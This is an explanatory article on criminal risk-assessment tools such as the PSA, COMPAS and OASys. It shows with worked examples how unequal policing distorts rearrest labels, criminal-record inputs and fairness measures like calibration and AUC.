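# Proxy variables in criminal risk assessment: how policing intensity enters predictions of reoffending

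## Risk-assessment tools and what they predict

A risk-assessment tool is a scoring rule or statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to have a new arrest or conviction within a set period. Judges consult these tools when deciding bail and, in some American states, sentences. Parole boards consult them before deciding on release, and prison and probation services use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. Bao, Zhou and colleagues write in *It's COMPASlicated* that there are hundreds of these tools, built by companies, non-profits and academics.

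To build most risk-assessment tools, a developer takes records of past cases and looks for features (age, criminal record, employment) that were associated with a recorded outcome. Each feature gets a weight based on the strength of that association, and the weights add up to a score. The score corresponds to a probability, or to a band such as "low" or "high". These bands are not standardized. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted probability of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool.

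The recorded outcome is usually rearrest, but courts and the public care about reoffending, whether or not anyone detects it.

### Tools in use in 2026

In the United States, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs decisions about release before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and an initiative called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research helps courts run it. According to the initiative's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, many counties and cities elsewhere also use it, and these jurisdictions together carry out hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The company Northpointe sells another American tool, COMPAS. A table of American tools by the think tank R Street Institute (2023) lists the input categories for COMPAS as criminal history, substance use, family, education and employment,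 and living situation. Northpointe does not disclose the specifics.

England and Wales have a national system. Prison and probation staff there complete the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a structured assessment of risks and needs with several statistical predictors inside it. One of these, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, was recently renamed the All Reoffending Predictor, as McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, note. Staff assess more than 1,300 people a day with OASys, by figures that the campaign group Statewatch obtained and published in Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. (Whether it is an "AI system" is a matter of dispute. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues class it as an actuarial tool with no AI in it.)

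A new tool, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, was due to replace OASys during 2026 and will still use actuarial reoffending data. One component, the Sentence Plan, launched nationally in April, according to the UK government's *Prisons and probation* page.

British police have also tried such tools, notably HART in Durham, which officers used for decisions about police bail. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that returned a sheet on individual risk assessment marked it as unacceptable, and they objected more to the premise than to the execution. The organisers had recruited mostly among people already working on racial bias in policing, so the result does not measure British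 opinion as a whole.

### The Public Safety Assessment, item by item

Staff score the PSA by filling in nine items from administrative records, without using anything the defendant tells them, and adding up points for three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new criminal arrest before trial, and a new violent criminal arrest. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A felony is a more serious crime than a misdemeanour. A dash means that the item does not count towards that score.

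| Item | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | New violent criminal arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at current arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
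| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Failures to appear in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The tool then converts the totals to scores on a scale. For a new criminal arrest, 0 points becomes a score of 1, 1–2 points becomes 2, 3–4 becomes 3, 5–6 becomes 4, 7–8 becomes 5, and 9–13 becomes 6. Failure to appear has its own six-step scale, and four or more points in the last column produce a "violence flag".

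Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting who has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and a pending drug charge. In the prediction of a new criminal arrest, the defendant gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. The total of 6 points converts to a score of 4. Without the pending charge, the total would be 3 points and the score would be 3. The largest number of points therefore comes from an accusation that no court has ruled on. The table has no entry for how often police patrol or search the streets where the defendant lives.

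The developers had collected about 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that only about half were usable. In the rest, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The first problem limits such tools in general, because rearrest can be observed only for people whom a judge released.

Each jurisdiction draws up its own matrix that matches scores to conditions of release, and judges may depart from the matrix. The PSA guidelines advise against ever using the tool to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, did so for the highest scores after adopting the tool in 2015, as Bao and colleagues point out.

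### From offence to conviction

Between an offence and the record that a tool can use lies a series of steps, and cases drop out at each one.

The offence must first come to police attention. A victim or witness may report it, or officers may discover it themselves through a patrol, stop or search. There is seldom anyone to report drug possession. Police may then identify and arrest a suspect. They or a prosecutor bring a charge, and a court may convict.

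In England and Wales, police recorded 5.2 million offences in the year to December 2025, while the national crime survey, which asks people about their experience as victims, estimated 9.6 million crimes, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026). The two counts cover different lists of offences, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much crime police don't record. A 2003 survey suggested that about 3.8 million people aged 10 to 65 had committed an offence in the previous year, while the official reoffending statistics for 2005/06 followed about 629,000 people. The Ministry of Justice describes the people in its reoffending figures as a small and probably unrepresentative sample of active offenders.

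Police have the most discretion early in the process. Commanders choose where to send patrols, and officers choose whom to stop and search, whether to let a matter go, issue a citation or make an arrest, and what charge to enter at booking. Prosecutors may later change that charge, drop it or divert the person into a programme that keeps the case out of court. Judges decide on release and sentence, and so affect the Public Safety Assessment's item on prior incarceration. Some of these decisions affect the score directly. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff use the charge at booking to judge whether the current offence is violent, and update the answer if the charge changes after a prosecutor's review.

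Tools measure reoffending at different stages of the criminal justice process. The PSA predicts arrest, and counts a citation or summons as an arrest. British tools predict "proven reoffending", which *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines as a conviction. The official statistics also count cautions, and they require an offence within one year that leads to a conviction or caution in that year or the following six months. A conviction is better evidence than an arrest that the person committed an offence. But nobody reaches court for an offence that police never found, so a measure based on convictions is still affected by where police chose to look.

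### Two kinds of proxy

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this field, and arguments about bias often run them together.

A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the outcome of interest, as rearrest does for reoffending. Developers train the tool to predict this label. A proxy feature is an input that carries information about something missing from the data, such as race or policing. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood. In a segregated city, the answer carries information about race and probably about police presence.

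The data do not record policing intensity, which is how much police presence, stopping, searching and charging a person or place is exposed to for a given level of offending. If equally many residents carry drugs on two streets, but officers search people daily on one and hardly ever on the other, the streets differ in policing intensity but not in conduct. A closely related quantity is the chance of arrest, the probability that an offence leads to the arrest of the person who committed it. If police arrest the thief in 150 of 1,000 thefts, the chance of arrest is 15%.

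Label bias is error in the proxy label that varies systematically with a person's features or group. Suppose that 1,000 people return from prison to each of two districts, and in each district 200 of them commit one new offence. If the chance of arrest is 20% in the first district and 40% in the second, the records show 40 rearrests in the first and 80 in the second. If the chance were 20% in both, the records would still miss most of the offences, but they would miss the same proportion in each district, so a comparison between the districts would be accurate.

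### Calibration and AUC

Developers usually report two measures of a tool's performance. One is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rearrest rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people scored at 20% should be rearrested.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well scores rank people, as the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two people who were rearrested had scores of 8 and 4, and two who were not had scores of 5 and 2. Of the four possible pairs, three are ranked correctly (8 over 5, 8 over 2 and 4 over 2), so the AUC is 0.75.

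A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that gives everybody the average rate is perfectly calibrated overall but useless for ranking. Craik and colleagues found the reverse in the OASys predictor for offences involving indecent images of children, which ranked people excellently but substantially underpredicted how many would reoffend. Both measures compare scores with the recorded outcome. In the example of the two districts, a tool that gave 4% to everyone in the first and 8% to everyone in the second would be perfectly calibrated for rearrest, although the rate of reoffending is 20% in both.

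### The dispute over COMPAS

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over the following two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did have a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

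Northpointe responded with a different comparison. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers outside the company, also found that COMPAS scores were calibrated.

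Both sets of figures were sound enough, and mathematicians soon showed why they could coexist. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group with a rearrest. PPV is the share of high scorers who go on to a rearrest. FPR is the share of people without a rearrest who scored high, and FNR is the share of people with a rearrest who scored low. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, the formula would give an FPR of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. This gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Unless a tool produces no false positives, it cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in groups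 with different base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that needs no cut-off between low and high risk. Let x be the average score of people without a rearrest and y the average score of people with one. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Equal treatment of errors requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Similarly, a tool can nearly meet all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software.

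Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a mistake in assembling the two-year Broward file had inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main contrast still holds.

Both sides treated rearrest as the true measure of reoffending. ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, and Northpointe's own validation study had required an arrest with fingerprints and a filed charge. Kleinberg and colleagues gloss recidivism as "future arrest" and treat it as the correct answer that a score should approach. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism, but this doubt did not enter the calculations. A "false positive"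 in this dispute is someone with a medium or high score and no new arrest, which includes anyone with such a score who reoffended but was not arrested. The impossibility result depends on the base rates of 51% and 39%, which are also rates of rearrest, and it is impossible to tell from the Broward records how much of the gap between them comes from conduct and how much from unequal chances of arrest.

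## How unequal chances of arrest distort the predicted outcome

### The detection equation

A person can get a new arrest in two ways: by committing an offence that leads to one, or through a wrongful arrest. For people with a given set of features, the probability of rearrest is therefore

P(rearrest) = P(offence) × d + P(no offence) × w

Here d is the chance of arrest, and w is the chance that police arrest someone who committed no offence in the period.

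Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived the same equation for any yes-or-no label that contains errors. They require d to be larger than w. If the two were equal, police would arrest offenders and non-offenders at the same rate, and an arrest would carry no information about conduct. When the condition holds, the equation can be turned around:

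P(offence) = (P(rearrest) − w) / (d − w)

A developer who knew d and w for every kind of person could use this to recover the true probabilities, but criminal justice records contain neither number.

Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend. Police arrest 40% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% of those in group B, and make no wrongful arrests. The rearrest rates are then 30% × 40% = 12% in group A and 30% × 60% = 18% in group B. A perfect predictor of rearrest would therefore score group B 50% higher than group A on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. More data would not correct this, because the estimates would only get closer to 12% and 18%.

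Wrongful arrests can add to the gap. If w is 1% in group A and 2% in group B, the rates become 12.7% and 19.4%. Even a small w matters because it applies to the 70% of each group who committed no offence. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, set w to zero to keep the algebra manageable, though they admit this is implausible. The examples below also use w = 0.

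By the same equation, if black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often, a chance of arrest about 1.3 times as high for black defendants would be enough to produce the rearrest rates of 51% and 39%. For violent offences alone, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives rearrest rates of 21% and 12%, so the chance of arrest would have to be 1.75 times as high. These ratios are the differences in policing needed to explain the whole gap, not estimates of what police in Broward County did. The larger ratio is needed for violent crime, where the paper reports little evidence of racial bias in arrests.

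### Repeated offences

Many people who reoffend do so more than once, and a single arrest is enough to count as a rearrest. If someone commits n offences, each with the same independent chance of arrest d, the probability of avoiding arrest every time is (1 − d)^n. The probability of at least one arrest is

1 − (1 − d)^n

Real arrests are not independent (officers may watch a person more closely after the first one), but the formula shows how small chances accumulate.

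| Number of offences | Rearrest if d = 2% | Rearrest if d = 4% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 18.5% | 8.9 |
| 35 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 25.3 |
| 200 | 98.2% | over 99.9% | 1.7 |

With few offences, doubling the chance of arrest nearly doubles the probability of rearrest. If the chance of arrest per offence is 2% for one group and 4% for another, the gap between their probabilities of rearrest is widest at around 35 offences and then closes, because almost everyone is eventually arrested. Someone who commits ten drug offences at a 2% chance of arrest has an 18.3% probability of rearrest, almost the same as someone who commits five at 4%. A tool trained on rearrest cannot distinguish the more frequent offender from the more heavily policed one.

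For some offences the chance of arrest is far below 2%. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* (Burns, Caulkins and colleagues, 2013) cites an American estimate of one arrest in about 3,000 episodes of cannabis use. At that rate, a person who uses cannabis once a day for a year has an 11.5% probability of arrest. If the chance per episode were twice as high, the probability would be 21.6%.

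Burns and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about inferring unequal policing from unequal arrests. In a 2011 survey, black respondents made up 13% of the past year's cannabis users and 23% of the users who reported a drug arrest, but they also made 24% of the purchases. If the risk of arrest comes mostly from buying, part of the difference in arrests lies in n, the number of risky acts, and not in d. However, Burns and colleagues mention research suggesting that black users buy outdoors more often, which would raise the chance of arrest for each purchase.

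### Offences that police find for themselves

The distortion is largest for offences that are common, rarely detected and found through proactive policing (patrols, stops and searches). When people offend often, a small difference in the chance of arrest adds up, as in the table. The chance of arrest can also vary more between districts when detection is low. A 2% chance in one district could be five or ten times as high in another, whereas an 80% chance could be at most 1.25 times as high.

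Proactive policing makes the chance of arrest vary with place. Burglary victims usually call the police wherever they live, but whether police discover drug possession depends on an officer being nearby and deciding to search. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly find through proactive policing.

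Many tools predict an arrest for any new offence, and so combine offences with very different chances of arrest. Suppose that in each of two districts, 10% of released people commit one violent offence and 40% commit five drug offences each. The chance of arrest for a violent offence is 50% in both districts, but the chance for each drug offence is 2% in one and 4% in the other. If violent and drug offending are unrelated, 5% of people in both districts are rearrested for a violent offence, but 8.7% in the first district and 12.0% in the second are rearrested for any offence. This difference comes entirely from drug policing, but a tool that predicts any new arrest will count it as a difference in risk.

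### Why the usual checks miss the distortion

A calibration test compares scores with arrests, and reoffending does not enter into it. Any combination of conduct and policing that multiplies out to 12% and 18% will therefore pass:

| Explanation | Reoffending in A | Chance of arrest in A | Reoffending in B | Chance of arrest in B | Rearrest in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only conduct differs | 30% | 40% | 45% | 40% | 12% and 18% |
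| Only policing differs | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 12% and 18% |
| Both differ, in opposite directions | 60% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 12% and 18% |

Suppose group A reoffends twice as often as group B but is policed so much less heavily that it still gets the lower score. The calibration test gives the same result in all three cases, however large the sample.

Among people with a score of 12%, if the chances of arrest are again 40% in group A and 60% in group B, 30% of those in group A reoffend (12% ÷ 40%), compared with 20% of those in group B (12% ÷ 60%). The same score therefore corresponds to different rates of reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues call this problem "target variable bias", and warn that a model that appears fair as a predictor of rearrest may be unfair as a predictor of reoffending. Chouldechova raised the same doubt about the COMPAS debate in 2017, noting that American police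 cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Scores of 12% and 18% are both too low when 30% of people reoffend. If the groups are the same size, police arrest half of all reoffenders, so a developer might try to correct the scores by doubling them. The average score would then be right, at 30%, but group A's score of 24% would understate its reoffending and group B's score of 36% would overstate it.

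A single cut-off has the same problem. Suppose a court wants closer supervision for everyone with at least a 25% probability of reoffending. That corresponds to a 10% probability of rearrest in group A and 15% in group B. Menon and colleagues show that cut-offs shift even when errors in both directions are equally likely, unless the cut-off is exactly 50%.

AUC, the measure of how well scores rank people, can also mislead. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in group A gets a score of 12% while everyone in group B gets 18%. The AUC for rearrest is 0.56, slightly better than guessing, but the AUC for reoffending is 0.5 because the groups reoffend equally often. The scores appear to have some skill only because they reflect differences in policing. A developer who removed the group difference would see the AUC for rearrest fall to 0.5 and might conclude that making the tool fairer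 had made it less accurate, although it would predict reoffending as well as before.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use COMPAS to argue that those who claim fairness reduces accuracy are measuring accuracy against a biased outcome. The logic is sound, but they cannot show from their data that fairer models predict reoffending better, because they count errors using ProPublica's two-year follow-up, which also consists of arrests.

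Another common check is whether two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. If they do, evaluators often declare the tool objective, according to an information sheet used by Jorgensen and colleagues. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) objects that this check assumes equal chances of arrest. If each offence carries a 2% chance of arrest, one arrest corresponds to 50 offences on average, and at 4% it corresponds to 25. Two people with matching records may therefore have offended at quite different rates, and a tool that gives them the same score can look less biased than it is.

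### Error that is equal across groups

Missed offences distort predictions much less if police miss them at the same rate everywhere. With a constant d, every probability of reoffending shrinks by the same factor. At d = 40%, true probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% become 4%, 8% and 12%. These scores are too low, but they put people in the right order, and one multiplier would correct them all. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits earlier work with proving that, under constant error rates, the model with the highest AUC on the faulty labels also has the highest AUC on the correct ones. The developer still has less data to learn from, for example 120 recorded rearrests instead of 300 recorded reoffenders.

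If d, the chance that someone who reoffends is arrested, varies between people, the scores can rank them in the wrong order. A person with a 30% probability of reoffending and a 40% chance of arrest if they do gets a score of 12%. Someone with a 25% probability of reoffending and a 60% chance of arrest gets 15%, and so ranks as the greater risk.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) works through the equivalent result for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. If the error in the label is unrelated to the features and to the true outcome, the regression recovers the correct weights on average. If the error is correlated with a feature, the predictions will generally be wrong in a way that is also correlated with that feature. Missed arrests do not quite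 meet the condition for correct weights, because police can only miss people who did offend, so the error depends on the true outcome. But if everyone who offends has the same chance of arrest, all the weights shrink in proportion and the predictions still rank people in the same order.

Unequal policing can affect individual scores only if a tool also has features that carry information about it. If nothing in the data distinguished group A from group B, the best predictor of rearrest would give everyone 15%. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much such features matter. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data of seven datasets. They then tested the models on unaltered labels and measured how much the groups differed in the share of favourable cases that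 a model identified correctly.

In a dataset on income, changing 20% of the favourable labels for women widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, and changing all of them widened it to 0.55. In the COMPAS data, where the change amounted to recording a reoffence for black defendants who had none, the gap started at 0.17 and never changed by a statistically significant amount. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this difference to proxy features. The other features in the income data predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93, while those in the COMPAS data predicted race with an AUC of 0.69. When they removed the strongest proxies from the income data, changing the labels had less effect.

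This result is somewhat reassuring about tools with few inputs, but the experiment's "unaltered" COMPAS labels are themselves arrest records, with whatever bias they already contained. Ceccon and colleagues also did not test the same amount of error spread evenly across groups, so the claim that equal error is relatively harmless rests on the mathematics.

### Missing outcomes for detained people

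People sometimes confuse label bias with the selective labels problem, in which past decisions to detain people hide the outcomes that tools are meant to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on released defendants estimates the chance of rearrest among people whom a judge already considered safe to release, which is a narrower question than the court's. Developers can see which outcomes are missing because of detention, but label bias puts "no rearrest" in the file of a person who did reoffend, and nothing marks the entry as wrong. If judges released everyone, no outcomes would be hidden by detention, but label bias would remain. Selective labels also have a partial remedy, because some judges release people whom others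 would detain, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers can use this variation to estimate the missing outcomes. Even so, every method of filling them in depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

### Is rearrest the right target after all?

However, rearrest may be the outcome a decision-maker wants to predict. Fogliato and colleagues accept that recorded outcomes "may be of interest in their own right". A sheriff planning jail space, for example, needs to know how many people the police will bring in, whatever the reason. For that purpose, 18% is the correct figure for group B, and adjusting for policing would make the forecast worse.

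The argument can also hold for services that help people stay out of trouble with the police. Chouldechova points out that some tools, including one used in the American federal system, are meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score can bring a benefit. If the service offers legal advice or help with keeping court dates, it may be sensible to allocate it by people's chance of arrest. But if it offers treatment meant to reduce offending, a tool trained on rearrest will allocate too little of it to group A, where more of the people who need it go undetected.

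The argument is much weaker for detention. Detention is usually justified on grounds of public safety, and as Fogliato and colleagues observe, a crime harms society whether or not it leads to an arrest. Suppose a judge could detain 1,000 people from either group, and detention would stop 300 of them from reoffending during that time. If reoffending were measured by rearrest, detention would appear to stop 180 people in group B but only 120 in group A. A court that followed the scores would therefore detain people from group B first, with no gain in safety if the two groups' offences were equally serious.

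Arrests take up police and court time, which could be a reason to predict them, but that burden depends partly on police decisions. If commanders halved the number of searches in group B's neighbourhoods, its members' scores would eventually fall without any change in their conduct. The case for detaining them therefore depends partly on where the authorities send officers. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) similarly argues that living in a heavily policed neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests but wrongly suggests more criminal behaviour.

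Developers do not consistently say that their tools predict arrest. The PSA labels its outcome "new criminal arrest", but Northpointe's guide for COMPAS users, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, defines recidivism as a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years. A judge who relies on that definition will take the score as a prediction of offending rather than arrest.

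## Criminal records as a measure of past policing

Most tools rely heavily on the criminal record, so the chance of arrest affects the information that goes into a tool as well as the outcome it predicts. Two people who have done the same things can have different records.

### What each item counts

The count of prior arrests depends most directly on policing. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) describes the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers complete when someone begins supervision. One or two prior arrests add 1 point, three to six add 2, and seven or more add 3, which is more than any other item can add. A person who commits 100 minor offences can expect two arrests in a district where the chance of arrest for each offence is 2%, and four in a district where it is 4%. The same conduct would typically add 1 point in the first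 district and 2 in the second.

Some tools treat an early first arrest as a sign of higher risk. Suppose two teenagers each commit ten offences a year from their 14th birthday. If one has a 2% chance of arrest for each offence, the first arrest comes after 50 offences on average, at about age 19. If the other has a 4% chance, it comes after 25 offences, at about 16½. Officers also choose whether to arrest a teenager or give them a warning. Prins (2019), in *Criminogenic or Criminalized?*, used data on 503 boys followed from before their first arrest into early adulthood. According to Palo Alto University's *Criminogenic Risk Assessment*, Prins found that marijuana use, race and alcohol use were the strongest predictors of a first arrest after controlling for age, although the estimates were too imprecise to rank the top ten predictors with confidence.

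A pending charge begins with a police decision to arrest. Prosecutors then decide whether to pursue it, and the speed of the courts affects how long it stays open. People who are arrested more often are more likely to have an earlier case still open at their next arrest. If every case takes six months and arrests come at random times, someone arrested once every two years on average has about a 22% chance of having another case open at any given arrest. For someone arrested once a year on average, the chance is about 39%.

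A defendant's record of failures to appear depends both on their own conduct and on how many cases police and prosecutors bring, because each case creates court dates that the defendant could miss. Someone with a 10% chance of missing any given date has a 19% chance of at least one failure to appear over two dates, and a 47% chance over six.

### The Surveillance Ceiling

Extra entries in the record can make a "high-risk" flag less reliable for a heavily policed group. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this for simple tools that count yes-or-no markers, such as a prior conviction or a pending charge, and flag anyone with enough of them. Pollanen calls the result the Surveillance Ceiling.

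The theorem assumes that two groups reoffend at the same rate, and that each marker is equally common among reoffenders in both groups but more common among non-reoffenders in the heavily policed group. It also assumes that the markers are independent among people in the same group with the same outcome, so having one marker does not change the chance of having another. Under these assumptions, a flag is less likely to be correct in the heavily policed group, however many markers are needed to trigger it.

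Suppose a tool has five markers and flags anyone with at least three. If each marker has probability p, the probability of a flag is

P(flag) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Let p be 60% for reoffenders in both groups. For everyone else, let it be 10% in the lightly policed group and 20% in the heavily policed one. The tool then flags 68% of reoffenders, along with 0.9% of the other people in the first group and 5.8% in the second. If 3% of each group reoffend, the results for 10,000 people are:

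| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 205 | 205 |
| Other people with a flag | 83 | 562 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 71% | 27% |

Doubling the frequency of the markers multiplies false alarms by almost seven, because a false alarm requires at least three markers in the same person. Recalibration changes the probability attached to each score but leaves people in the same order, so it would not remove the problem.

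The flags in this example are much more accurate than those of real tools. Pollanen measures the strength of a flag by its likelihood ratio (LR), which is the share of reoffenders with a flag divided by the share of other people with one. If b is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is

PPV = 1 / (1 + (1 − b)/b × 1/LR)

The likelihood ratios in the example are about 80 and 12, while Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6 for violent rearrest. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, 11% of flags are correct. Real markers overlap (anyone with a prior prison sentence also has a prior conviction), so five of them provide less information than five independent ones. Pollanen also considers ten moderately correlated markers, each found in 15% of people who do not reoffend in the lightly policed group and 35% in the other. In the lightly policed group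 64% of flags are correct, compared with 11% in the other.

Under the theorem, the ratio between the two false alarm rates also grows exponentially as a tool adds markers. With ten independent markers and a flagging threshold of six, the ratio in the example above would rise from 7 to 43, but false alarms would be so rare that 99% and 75% of flags in the two groups would be correct.

Some of the assumptions are doubtful. Heavier policing probably adds markers to reoffenders' records too, which would help the tool find them. When Pollanen allows for a modest effect of this kind in the ten-marker case, the gap in accuracy shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. A court could also raise its threshold for acting to four of the five markers in the heavily policed group. This would increase the share of flags that are correct from 27% to 61%, but reduce the share of reoffenders flagged from 68%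 to 34%.

More seriously, the theorem assumes equal base rates, but heavier policing also raises the recorded rate of rearrest. Suppose police arrest 40% of reoffenders in the lightly policed group and 80% in the heavily policed group, with no wrongful arrests. In the table, 71% of flags in the lightly policed group and 27% in the heavily policed group are correct. Measured by rearrest, only 28% and 21% would appear correct, so a validation study would miss most of the gap.

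Pollanen compares the theorem with the COMPAS data from Broward County. On average, black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. This fits the theorem, but the same pattern could arise if black defendants had committed more offences in the past.

### Charges that did not lead to conviction

Police can also affect a recommendation through the charges they enter at booking. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) studied this in San Francisco, which piloted the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2016 to mid-2017. Officers had wide discretion over booking charges and almost no oversight. An officer who found one illegal gun could book the person for three. Prosecutors usually took about 48 hours to review the charges, but staff ran the tool within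 24 hours so that low-risk people could leave jail quickly.

San Francisco had added rules about charges to the tool's scores. Certain serious charges, such as murder or robbery, automatically led to a recommendation against release, as did a violent charge combined with the tool's violence flag. Charges on another list, including arson, raised the recommended supervision by one level.

Lum and colleagues matched 1,916 assessments to court records. For the 88% in which every charge had been resolved, they recalculated the recommendation using only the charges that ended in conviction. The booking charges had produced a stricter recommendation in 27.4% of these cases. Booking charges automatically excluded 29.4% of defendants from a release recommendation, compared with 8.7% when only conviction charges were used.

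Charges that later failed triggered an exclusion for 24.5% of black defendants and 18.1% of others. Yet the share with a stricter final recommendation was almost the same, at 27.2% and 27.5%. More black defendants had scores that already put them at or near the strictest level, so an exclusion often did not change their recommendation. Lum and colleagues warn that if a city made its matrix more lenient, the racial gap in exclusions could start to affect recommendations.

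A conviction is an imperfect test of whether a charge was fair. Some guilty people are acquitted, and some defendants plead guilty to a charge in another case as part of a deal covering both. Removing the cases with such deals lowered the figures but did not change the overall pattern. Errors can also run in the other direction, because high booking charges can influence plea bargaining and so lead to more serious convictions.

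Much of the effect came from San Francisco's rules about charges, which the developer of the Public Safety Assessment has since turned into optional guidance. The 27.4% figure therefore does not apply to every court that uses the tool. But booking charges still affect the tool's item on violent offences, and a weak charge counts as pending if police arrest the person again before that charge is dropped.

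### From score to supervision to a longer record

An arrest can change a person's behaviour as well as their record. Prins studied boys from Pittsburgh public schools to test whether arrests and convictions increased three things that risk assessments often measure: antisocial attitudes, antisocial behaviour and friendships with people who offend. The boys answered repeated surveys between the ages of 7 and 28, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*.

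Prins used two methods. In one, Prins weighted the data to make boys with and without an arrest more comparable in characteristics such as school performance, mental health and neighbourhood. In the other, Prins examined changes within each boy over time, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant. Arrests raised all three risk factors, and convictions raised them less. Neither method fully rules out that some change in a boy's life led to both the arrest and the new friends or attitudes.

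*Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?* also found this pattern among British twins. Identical twins who had spent a night in jail showed a larger increase in delinquency between ages 12 and 18 than co-twins who had not. Comparing identical twins removes differences in genes and shared upbringing, but one twin's behaviour may have worsened first and led to the night in jail.

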